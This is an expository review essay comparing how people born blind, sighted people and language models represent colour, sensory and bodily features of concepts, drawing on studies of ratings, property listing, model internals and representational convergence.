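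Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Between 30% and 50% of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. But Kim and colleagues accept that their data cannot fully rule out Locke's own explanation, that a blind listener who hears that polar bears are white has no memory of white to attach the fact to. The groups also differed when they sorted animals by diet, which is hardly a visual property, so missing visual information may not explain every difference.

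*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments that Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues ran with 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Practically all the sighted people said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind people did. Participants also judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, and here the groups largely agreed. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and that two books might well differ.

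The second experiment used invented objects that nobody could have seen or read about, so participants could not answer from memory. They imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as the "Enly", a green gem the islanders used for power, and the yellow "Kanpa", which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. They then judged how likely the next object of that kind was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers. With real objects, blind people had distinguished slightly less than sighted people between natural things and artefacts whose colour has no function, but this difference disappeared with the invented ones.

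In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that all the sighted participants said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said they are black to absorb heat. The blind participants' explanation is sensible and shows an understanding of how an animal's colour can help it survive, which someone who scored only the colour would miss. Bedny concludes, contrary to Locke, that conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

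People can also know an object's colour without using it to compare or group objects. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people's similarity judgments of common objects correlated with sighted people's at more than 0.88. Yet blind people gave colour less weight, even those who knew that bananas are yellow. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most participants in that study named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when they sorted them into groups. Correctly naming an object's colour therefore does not show that colour plays the same role in someone's concept of the object as it does for sighted people.

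### How many colours does a fairy tale book have?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. They put the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The artefacts formed 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting in the other.

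They used 40 of the sighted people as a reference group and compared everyone else with that group's average. The table gives the correlations. The last column is for the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book has than the manual.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
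| Blind with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

(The first column averages the correlations of individual people, and the second compares group averages, so a number in one column is not comparable with a number in the other.)

Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people infer how colourful an object is from what its maker intended. Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, and by the same margin. A separate group of 20 sighted people rated how much having many colours would help each object's function, and these ratings correlated with the colour estimates at 0.84 for sighted participants and 0.82 for blind participants. The two groups' explanations differed. One sighted participant said of fairy tale books that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant reasoned that they are for children and that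 colours grab a child's attention. The researchers add that remembered facts would be of limited use to a blind person, because they help only with objects that someone has described, or with similar ones.

This is a good argument, but GPT-4 complicates it. The model also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin as people. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it has anything like a causal model of colourfulness or imitates one by drawing on a huge memory of text. If the model's estimates can't settle that question, blind people's estimates alone can't establish how they reason either. The argument has to rest on people's explanations and on the limits of human memory. The model's own explanations are poor evidence. When the researchers asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen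 one.

Averaging could account for part of the gap between 0.59 and GPT-4's 0.50, because an average over 40 people smooths out individual quirks and the paper mentions no such averaging for GPT-4. Some of the model's answers were odd, though. For example, it gave tape for scrapbooking far more colours, relative to its other answers, than people did. The researchers take the within-pair results as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. But with only 30 pairs, the true correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people, measured at 0.23, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.55.

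GPT-4's answers to simple questions about colour are closer to sighted people's than blind people's answers are. Hauptman and colleagues note that it labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. Smaller models sometimes label bananas green because writers are more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual, but this bias does not mislead blind people.

A model can also learn which things people perceive more easily than others, yet misjudge how much they perceive overall. Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024), in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, asked blind people, sighted people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely someone would be to see or hear a thing next to them, across the street or a block away. The models' answers correlated highly with people's, but both models underestimated how much people can perceive. A correlation cannot reveal this kind of error, because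 adding the same amount to every answer leaves it unchanged.

### Colour metaphors

In *Statistical or embodied* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues asked people and ChatGPT which colours go with words that have no usual colour, and what various colour metaphors mean. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), the participants included more than 500 men with typical colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, who chose from a list of a dozen colours. The model, GPT-3.5, answered each question more than 100 times.

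Surprisingly, about 20% to 40% of people chose the same colour for any given word, compared with 8% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 also had stable associations, and like people it linked "math" with blue. But for the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. Overall, colour-blind and colour-seeing people shared more associations with each other than with the model.

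GPT-3.5 did worse when a task required more than producing an association. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while the model chose purple. McNulty (2025), in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?*, reports that the model sensibly explained "it was a very pink party" by linking pink to happiness, but failed more often to explain novel metaphors such as "the meeting made him burgundy". Professional painters had an advantage with novel metaphors and were the most likely to explain them through bodily experience.

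Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on the statistics of language, their answers should have been closer to the model's than to those of people with typical vision, but they were not. However, testing colour-blind people doesn't isolate the effect of language. As Guilbeault says in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), most of them see some colours, the rest see shades of grey, and all of them have emotions and hear sounds. The painters' advantage could also come from language, since painters presumably talk and read about colour more than other people do. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old now, and its trouble with opposites might come from weak reasoning and have little to do with its inability to see.

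In the study of 93 colours, GPT-4 matched typical viewers far better than colour-blind people did, which is the reverse of the result here. The two studies used different models and tasks. A colour-blind man may misjudge how different a red and a green look, but that has little to do with whether he links mathematics with blue.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind and sighted people could give similar answers about colour but store the knowledge differently. Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi, Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues compared the brains of the two groups in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020). A region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in sighted people. In *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (2023), Lu, Wang and Bi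 identify one of these other regions as the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and say it relies on the experience of seeing colour. A sighted person would then have at least two forms of colour knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and inference, and a person born blind would have only the second.

Caramazza compares the way blind people learn "red" to the way most people learn "quark" or "justice". Harvard University's *Making sense of how the blind 'see' color* describes an earlier brain-scanning study in which blind people's responses to "red" were in the same areas as their responses to "justice". Caramazza does not claim that this settles whether blind and sighted people have different concepts of red, which he calls a philosophical question for now.

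The form that comes from the senses does not need language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found that monkeys, which have no developed language system, know the colours of objects. In people, though, the two forms seem to work together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, studied 33 stroke patients whose visual regions were largely intact. The patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether the real thing was red. The more a stroke had damaged the connection between the visual regions and the language region in the temporal lobe, the more weakly activity in the visual regions reflected the objects' colours, and the worse the patient did on tests of object colour. Damage to the early visual pathway did not explain the result. So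 even sighted people may rely partly on language to know what colour an object usually is.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Blind people can learn about colour from language, but they understand that language with the help of everything else they have experienced, so their success does not show that a model can learn about the world from text. The blind participant who reasoned about fairy tale books had presumably held books, been a child and known what it is like to have something grab their attention. Caramazza makes the related point that a speaker can describe a cup to a blind person as hard and concave because the listener has felt hard and concave things. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable", meaning that people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them through another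 sense. No property is remappable in this way for a text-only model, because it has no senses.

Action also matters. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people had to convey words with silent gestures. Blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for objects people can handle. For "banana", both groups might mime peeling one.

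The comparison is also unfair to blind people in one respect, because a large model has read far more than any person could. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 gives the usual colours of unfamiliar animals while many blind people are unsure about polar bears. Gaps in blind people's knowledge are therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

A blind person's brain differs from a sighted person's in more than the missing visual input. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind. This extra capacity may help them with difficult sentences.

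Blind people's success shows that people can reason well about a property without the sense that detects it. Finding out whether text is enough without any senses requires experiments on the models themselves. The GPT-4 results show that text contains a good deal of information about colourfulness, but they do not show that a model uses that information as a blind person does.

### Which person is the standard?

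Most of these studies treat sighted people as the reference. A team could test a model the same way, requiring it to agree with sighted people as closely as they agree with one another. In Hauptman and colleagues' task, the threshold would be 0.72, and people born blind would fail with 0.59. Few researchers would conclude that people born blind lack a human understanding of how colourful things are. Failing the same test therefore wouldn't show that a model lacks that understanding, although the model might fail for different reasons than blind people do.

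Sighted people also differ from one another. People born with red-green colour blindness still link colours with emotions in much the same way as everyone else, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. Some people with normal eyesight report that they cannot form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. It is therefore not obvious whether a model without imagery should count as different from people in general or only from most people.

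Ordinary concepts also vary between people. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues found in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are. They relate this to research showing that sighted adults in industrial societies tend to compare animals by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. A model that grouped birds by how they live could therefore match an ornithologist's judgments even if it differed from the average city dweller's.

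Different people's colour vision seems to have a good deal of common structure, even if their concepts of birds do not. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers used a model trained on other people's brain activity to predict which colour a person was looking at.

One practical answer is to choose a reference group that suits the model's task. People with typical colour vision are the obvious standard for a model that matches paint, and ornithologists may be a better one for a model that identifies birds. But even a well-chosen group can be wrong. In the animal study, most sighted people said that sharks have skin, and 20% said scales, compared with 55% of blind people. Sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily. A model that answered "scales" would be correct but would lose points for disagreeing with the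 sighted majority.

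## Which parts of human concepts do AI models recover?

A person born blind can still learn from other senses, but a text-only model has none, so whatever it gets right about sound or taste must have come from language. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) introduce the idea by imagining an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants left behind only a huge archive of text. They ask how much the visitors could learn from it about how the inhabitants perceived the world.

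### Sounds, colours and tastes

Marjieh and colleagues tested the early models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as codes for two colours, and asked how similar each pair was. They averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with people's judgments. The best model for each type of stimulus reached a correlation of 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

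The models also reproduced some finer structure. Western listeners tend to hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at that interval. Russian speakers use different words for light blue and dark blue, and GPT-4 did too when naming colours in Russian, though it used the light-blue word for more of the samples than people did.

Some of these results require little knowledge of what anything sounds like. A program could rank tones by loudness by comparing their decibel values. GPT-4 cited octaves and frequency ratios to justify its pitch ratings, and it could have learned about these from any introduction to music theory. Each prompt also contained three real human ratings as examples. Still, the researchers collected the pitch and consonant judgments themselves, so the models could not simply have remembered those from published tables.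 At least for the models without images, the results show that language contains a good deal of information about how people's perceptions are organised.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Most concepts involve several senses, as well as emotions and movements. To find out which of these aspects a model recovers, Xu and colleagues used two published sets of word ratings, known as norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including interoception (sensing the inside of the body), and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or the mouth. The comparison covered about 4,442 words that appear in both sets.

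GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google, rated the same words. For each feature, the researchers compared how well a model's ratings correlated with those of individual people with how well two people's ratings correlated with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model's ratings correlated less with a person's than another person's did.

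| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

A test is less likely to detect a difference between models and people when it has fewer people to compare. The Lancaster ratings had only 105 pairs of people for each sensory feature and 196 for each motor feature, compared with more than 22,000 for the Glasgow features. This should have made the sensory and motor tests easier to pass, but the models still failed most of them.

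The researchers then combined the features in each group and used RSA to compare how people and models arranged the words. Agreement was again highest for the non-sensorimotor features. For the OpenAI models, agreement was slightly lower on sensory features and much lower on movement features. The Google models did about equally badly on both.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. One is that people seldom describe it. Someone who writes about picking a rose is unlikely to mention how their fingers closed around the stem. The other is that concepts of movement depend more on having a body than concepts such as colour do. More text about movement should help if the first explanation is right, but not much if the second is.

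These models are now old. The OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023, and the Gemini version was 1.0. The table also shows how much the overall counts depend on the weaker models, since GPT-4, taken on its own, passed on 13 of the 18 features.

### Newer models rate the senses much better

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 features by rating their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. The average across all 21 models was 0.63.

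The strongest models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on the five sensory features, so the gap that Xu and colleagues found for the senses has become much smaller, at least in ratings. Movement is still a weakness. On the experiment's only movement question, which was about self-motion, models scored from slightly below zero to 0.69. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses but only 0.12 on self-motion.

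### What comes to mind when nobody names the feature

In a rating task, the researcher decides which feature matters. Someone thinking about justice in everyday life isn't given a feature to consider, and may think of a courtroom or remember being angry about an unfair decision. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also repeated two studies in which people had listed whatever properties came to mind for a word.

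In the first, participants listed four properties for each abstract noun. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example properties of "sympathy". The original researchers had sorted such answers into four categories: things people can sense (hug), social properties (friends), internal states (joy), and verbal associations (sun), which are related to the noun only by theme or symbol. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 of these nouns, ten times each, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sort the answers.

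About 33% of the properties people gave were internal states, and 26% were verbal associations. Internal states made up less than 14% of the properties given by both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while verbal associations made up 45% and 48%, respectively. The models also gave emotional or sensory properties to different words than people did. The researchers measured this by correlating the models' share of answers in each of the four categories with people's share across all the words, then averaging the four correlations. No model's average exceeded 0.38, while the estimated human ceiling was 0.97. The table compares these scores with those from the rating experiment.

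| | Listing properties | Rating, all features | Rating, senses | Rating, self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In the second study, people gave five clues that would help a partner guess a word. On abstract words, the best model reached 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92. The paper describes this gap as specific to abstract concepts, but its figures don't fully support that. The models did better on concrete words, at 0.36 to 0.53, but were still well below the 0.92 agreement among people.

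The models still did better at rating than at listing when the comparison was limited to the 93 words and the categories that the rating task shared with the first listing task. They reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the emotional or sensory side of a concept when a question mentions it, but do not draw on it as people do when answering freely. For example, a model may rate justice as closely related to emotion and yet list "law", "court", "scales" and "fairness".

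Allowing the models more answers did not close the gap in mentions of feelings: when the researchers asked for 8 or 12 properties, the share of internal states stayed at about half the human level or less. Training models to follow instructions seems to account for part of the gap. Two small models without this training scored 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for the trained versions under the same prompt. But even the models without the training gave far more verbal associations than people did.

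The human ceiling also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Sorting the properties is partly a matter of judgment, and two of the paper's authors agreed on only 69% of them. The original researchers sorted the people's answers, while a program sorted the models' answers. Any difference in how they sorted would lower the agreement between models and people without affecting the ceiling. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted some of the models' answers by hand and found that the scores changed very little, but they hadn't sorted the people's answers either. A better ceiling would come from a new group of people whose answers went through the same program. It would probably be below 0.97, although sorting errors seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

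### Models resemble one another more than they resemble people

In both listing studies, models from different companies agreed with one another about abstract words far more than they agreed with people. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text and similar training methods may explain this. Using the same program to sort every model's answers could also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, since on concrete words the models resembled people about as much as they resembled one another.

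This agreement makes it less useful to check one model by asking another. If three models list the same properties for "justice", that is weak evidence that people would list them. Pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation with people only to 0.39.

Models do not all differ from people in the same direction. Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, compared stories that people and 19 models wrote from the same 1,000 prompts. They scored each story's words using the Lancaster Norms and a separate set of norms for concreteness. Every model differed from people on at least 10 of the 12 measures. The Gemini models mostly used more sensory language than people, while most of the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. The differences were small, though statistically clear.

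Hicke and colleagues also looked at a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training, in which people marked which of two answers they preferred. The rejected answers contained more sensory language on 8 of the 12 measures, so training on such preferences may teach a model to avoid sensory words it would otherwise use. This can't be true of all such training, since the Gemini models had also learned to follow instructions.

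### Looking for the missing features inside a model

If a model can rate a word's emotional content but doesn't mention emotion when it lists properties, its internal activity may still contain the information. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information in two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features.

The researchers began with 425 nouns that published norms rate as strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, another model wrote ten sentences that ended with it, such as a riddle-like description of a surprise party for the word "surprise". The researchers removed the last word and recorded which features were active in the model being studied just before it would have produced that word. A feature became a candidate if it was active for at least five nouns of the same kind. They then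 measured each candidate's activity as the model prepared to list properties for the nouns from the rating experiment, and correlated it with people's ratings.

For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features correlated more strongly with people's ratings than the model's own ratings did. Picking the best of many candidates inflates the result, but across several hundred words, chance would very rarely produce a correlation much above 0.2.

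It is less clear what these features represent. One feature that tracked the sensory ratings responded to edible foods and things related to the mouth. It might represent taste, or it might represent the topic of food, which a model could learn from recipes. The two are hard to separate because most words for strong-tasting things are also words for food.

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested whether the features affected what the model wrote. They fixed one feature at a high value, a technique called steering, and had the 4B model list properties again. Raising the feature for internal states increased the share of such properties by 9.4%, and raising the social feature increased social properties by 14.7%. The gains for the sensory and motor features were about 5%. Raising the features can therefore change the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the model uses them when it answers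 normally. The researchers treat steering as a check on their feature labels and say that it does not close the gap with people.

### Beauty and the stomach

Interoception is a particularly hard case because nobody else can observe what a person feels inside the body, and people find such feelings difficult to describe. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) used data from 511 people who had rated the beauty of photographs and reported their own emotions and bodily sensations. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions about the same 347 photographs.

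The models rated pictures about 1.3 points higher for beauty than people did on a nine-point scale, but largely agreed with people about which emotions go with beauty. Joy and satisfaction went with beautiful pictures, and disgust and anxiety with ugly ones. One exception was awe, which all the models linked to beauty and people did not.

The results for bodily sensations were very different. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body had a clear link to beauty. Most of the models instead reported less sensation in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures, and showed no link between beauty and the upper abdomen.

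Abe and colleagues argue that language may not carry enough information about these sensations for a model to learn them. Their study can't separate this from two other possible causes. First, people clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Second, Anthropic's published principles for training Claude have included one that favours answers that do not imply having a body. A model trained this way might answer a question about its stomach badly even if it had learned a great deal about stomachs. Measuring how consistent the human pattern is would also require a second group of people to repeat the task.

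### The same choice for different reasons

A model can also score high while relying on different features than people do. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) took the 4.7 million human choices from the odd-one-out task and simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an older image-classification network. They then searched for a small set of dimensions that could predict people's choices and, separately, another that could predict the network's. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

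Two experts labelled each dimension as mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly about meaning (such as food or technology), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from images together with their descriptions.

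Even dimensions that looked the same in the pictures with the highest values differed in others. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension for animals. People's applied to animals consistently, but the network's was weak for some animals and strong for some cages and wire mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

To find out which dimensions decided a choice, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network picked the same picture because of different dimensions. Suppose the three pictures are a lime, a green apple and a hammer. A person might reject the hammer because it isn't food, and the network because it isn't round or green. Their choices would differ only with other pictures, such as a lime, a tennis ball and a banana. The overall RSA correlation between people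 and the network was 0.55, but this doesn't show whether the same dimensions decided their choices.

### What narrows the gap?

Training on images may help models recover the visual parts of human concepts. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision. How closely a feature relates to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26% between the text-only PaLM and Gemini.

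But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images, and other comparisons do not support a special role for images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on earlier models about as much for pitch and taste as for colour. The journal version, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), adds that GPT-4's judgments correlated highly with people's whether it received visual input or only text. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had models rate 3,611 words from the Lancaster Norms. GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, did no better than GPT-4. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two text-only Qwen models with same-sized versions that also take images, and both text-only models gave more human-like ratings. The models in each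 pair may differ in other ways, but together these comparisons suggest that adding images is not enough to make a model's judgments more human-like.

Model size may explain part of the apparent effect of images. Llama 3.1 takes only text, and the correlation between its ratings of the sensory features and people's was −0.16 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. A larger model can evidently be much better at these ratings even without images.

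Larger models don't do better on every test, however. They were no better at listing properties the way people do, and Qwen3 8B, a small model, ranked second of the 21. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of image models, found that size had essentially no effect on how well a model matched people's similarity judgments. The training data and goal mattered much more.

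The most direct method is to train a model on people's judgments. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words from the Lancaster Norms and tested it on 1,572 other words. The RSA correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58 and improved the model's ratings for movement, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses.

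Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did something similar for vision. They adjusted one model to fit people's choices of the odd one out among pictures, used it to generate a huge number of artificial choices about other pictures, and trained several more models on those. Before this training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit, probably because of similar textures and backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals.

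The team also collected new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The trained models agreed 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 62% for humans. This doesn't make the models more human than people, because the human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and a model that has learned the average view can do this better than most individuals.

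### Why training on a measure weakens it as evidence

If a model closely matches human ratings without having been trained to, one good explanation is that it has organised its concepts much as people do. Training on such ratings would explain the match by itself.

Suppose a researcher believes that a model with human-like sensory concepts has a 90% chance of scoring above 0.7, and that a model without them has a 20% chance. A high score then multiplies the odds that the model has such concepts by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After training on human ratings, the chances might be 95% and 85%. The same score would now multiply the odds by only 1.1. (These numbers are invented, but any training that helps both kinds of model reach a high score has this effect.)

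Wu and colleagues tested the model on new words, which rules out memorised answers but not a learned rule for producing ratings, such as giving all words for food a high number for taste. When they instead trained the model on multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound or feel like, its ratings barely improved. If training had given the model better sensory concepts in general, training on either task should have helped with the other. The result suggests that what the model learns depends largely on the format of the training task.

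A test can still be informative if it measures something the training didn't target. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how uncertain their models were about each choice with how long people took to decide. For pictures from very different categories, the correlation was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards. The training had used estimates of people's uncertainty but no response times. The trained models were also usually better at classifying images from a single example, and they did better on photographs that tend to mislead image models. These results are stronger evidence of a real change in the models than their higher agreement with people on odd-one-out choices.

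Models that nobody deliberately trained on human ratings may also have seen them, because researchers publish the ratings online and a company that collects text from the web could include them by accident. If so, some of the apparently untrained scores would partly result from that exposure. Any such exposure doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o-mini much, since its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's before Wu and colleagues trained it.

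### Do ratings show how a model represents things?

When Xu and colleagues first asked models how much they experience various things through the senses, the models replied that they have no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience those things. One could object that the ratings measure what a model can say about people rather than how the model itself represents those things.

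People can do the same for other species. A dog owner who knows that dogs experience lampposts mainly by smell would rate lampposts high on smell if asked to answer for dogs. But the owner's own concept of a lamppost would still be mostly about how it looks and the light it gives.

Xu and colleagues reply that a model has to use its internal representations to answer, even when the question is about people. The dog owner, too, must represent the fact about dogs somehow. A good rating therefore shows that the model has the information, but not that the information shapes its concept. Bad ratings are harder to dismiss. If a model can't predict how people experience movement even when asked directly, its concepts probably don't contain that information in a usable form, unless the wording of the question confused it.

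Human ratings have a milder version of the same problem. Lee and colleagues point out that people can sometimes complete such tasks using associations between words, without imagining the experience. Someone may rate "coffee" high on smell because they have often heard people mention its smell.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its statements. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form when they infer a concept from context. These representations predicted people's judgments and resembled patterns of activity in the human brain. The human-like structure therefore appears in the models' internal activity as well as in their statements about people. These results don't establish which features produce the structure, as Mahner and colleagues' animal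 dimension shows.

The objection may also apply to free listing, because a model's answers still depend on whose associations it gives, even though the question is about the word and not about people. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with people rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When they asked models to recall their personal experiences of the thing, the correlation fell for all three models tested.

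## Do models trained on different inputs arrive at the same picture of the world?

Models from different companies list mostly the same properties for "justice", while people list different ones. That difference may be temporary. If the world determines the best way to represent it, any sufficiently good learner should end up with roughly the same representation, whether it learned from text, photographs or through a body. People are good learners, so they presumably have something close to it already. A model would then become more human-like just by becoming more capable, even without a sense of smell or touch.

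### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks with different goals and training data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole of reality. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that casts them.

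One reason to expect models trained on different inputs to arrive at the same picture of the world is that few representations work for many tasks at once, and larger models are more likely to find one of them. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

The mathematical version of the argument describes an idealised world made up of separate events. Each kind of sensor turns every event into its own distinct observation, so that nothing about the event is lost. A learner then gives two observations a high similarity if they occur close together more often than chance would predict. Apart from a constant, its ideal similarities are

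similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose that roses and thorns each make up 1% of events and that 0.1% of neighbouring pairs combine the two. Chance would give 0.01%, so the ratio is 10 and the similarity is about 2.3. A camera that gives each event its own picture preserves these probabilities, and so does a writer who gives each event its own word. A learner trained on the pictures and another trained on the words would both arrive at 2.3, and they would agree in the same way about every other pair.

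Real sensors lose information. A photograph of a rose leaves out its scent, and Huh and colleagues ask how any picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations would align only to the extent that their inputs share information. A later paper, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), proves a related result for models that learn by predicting one view's representation from another's. Separately trained, such models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their inputs show the same world and the pairs of views they train on link the same states of that world. The paper suggests that this helps explain why ordinary language models only partly align with vision.

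To test real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

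N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for item i, and k is their length. If the picture of a rose and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, the rose scores 0.3.

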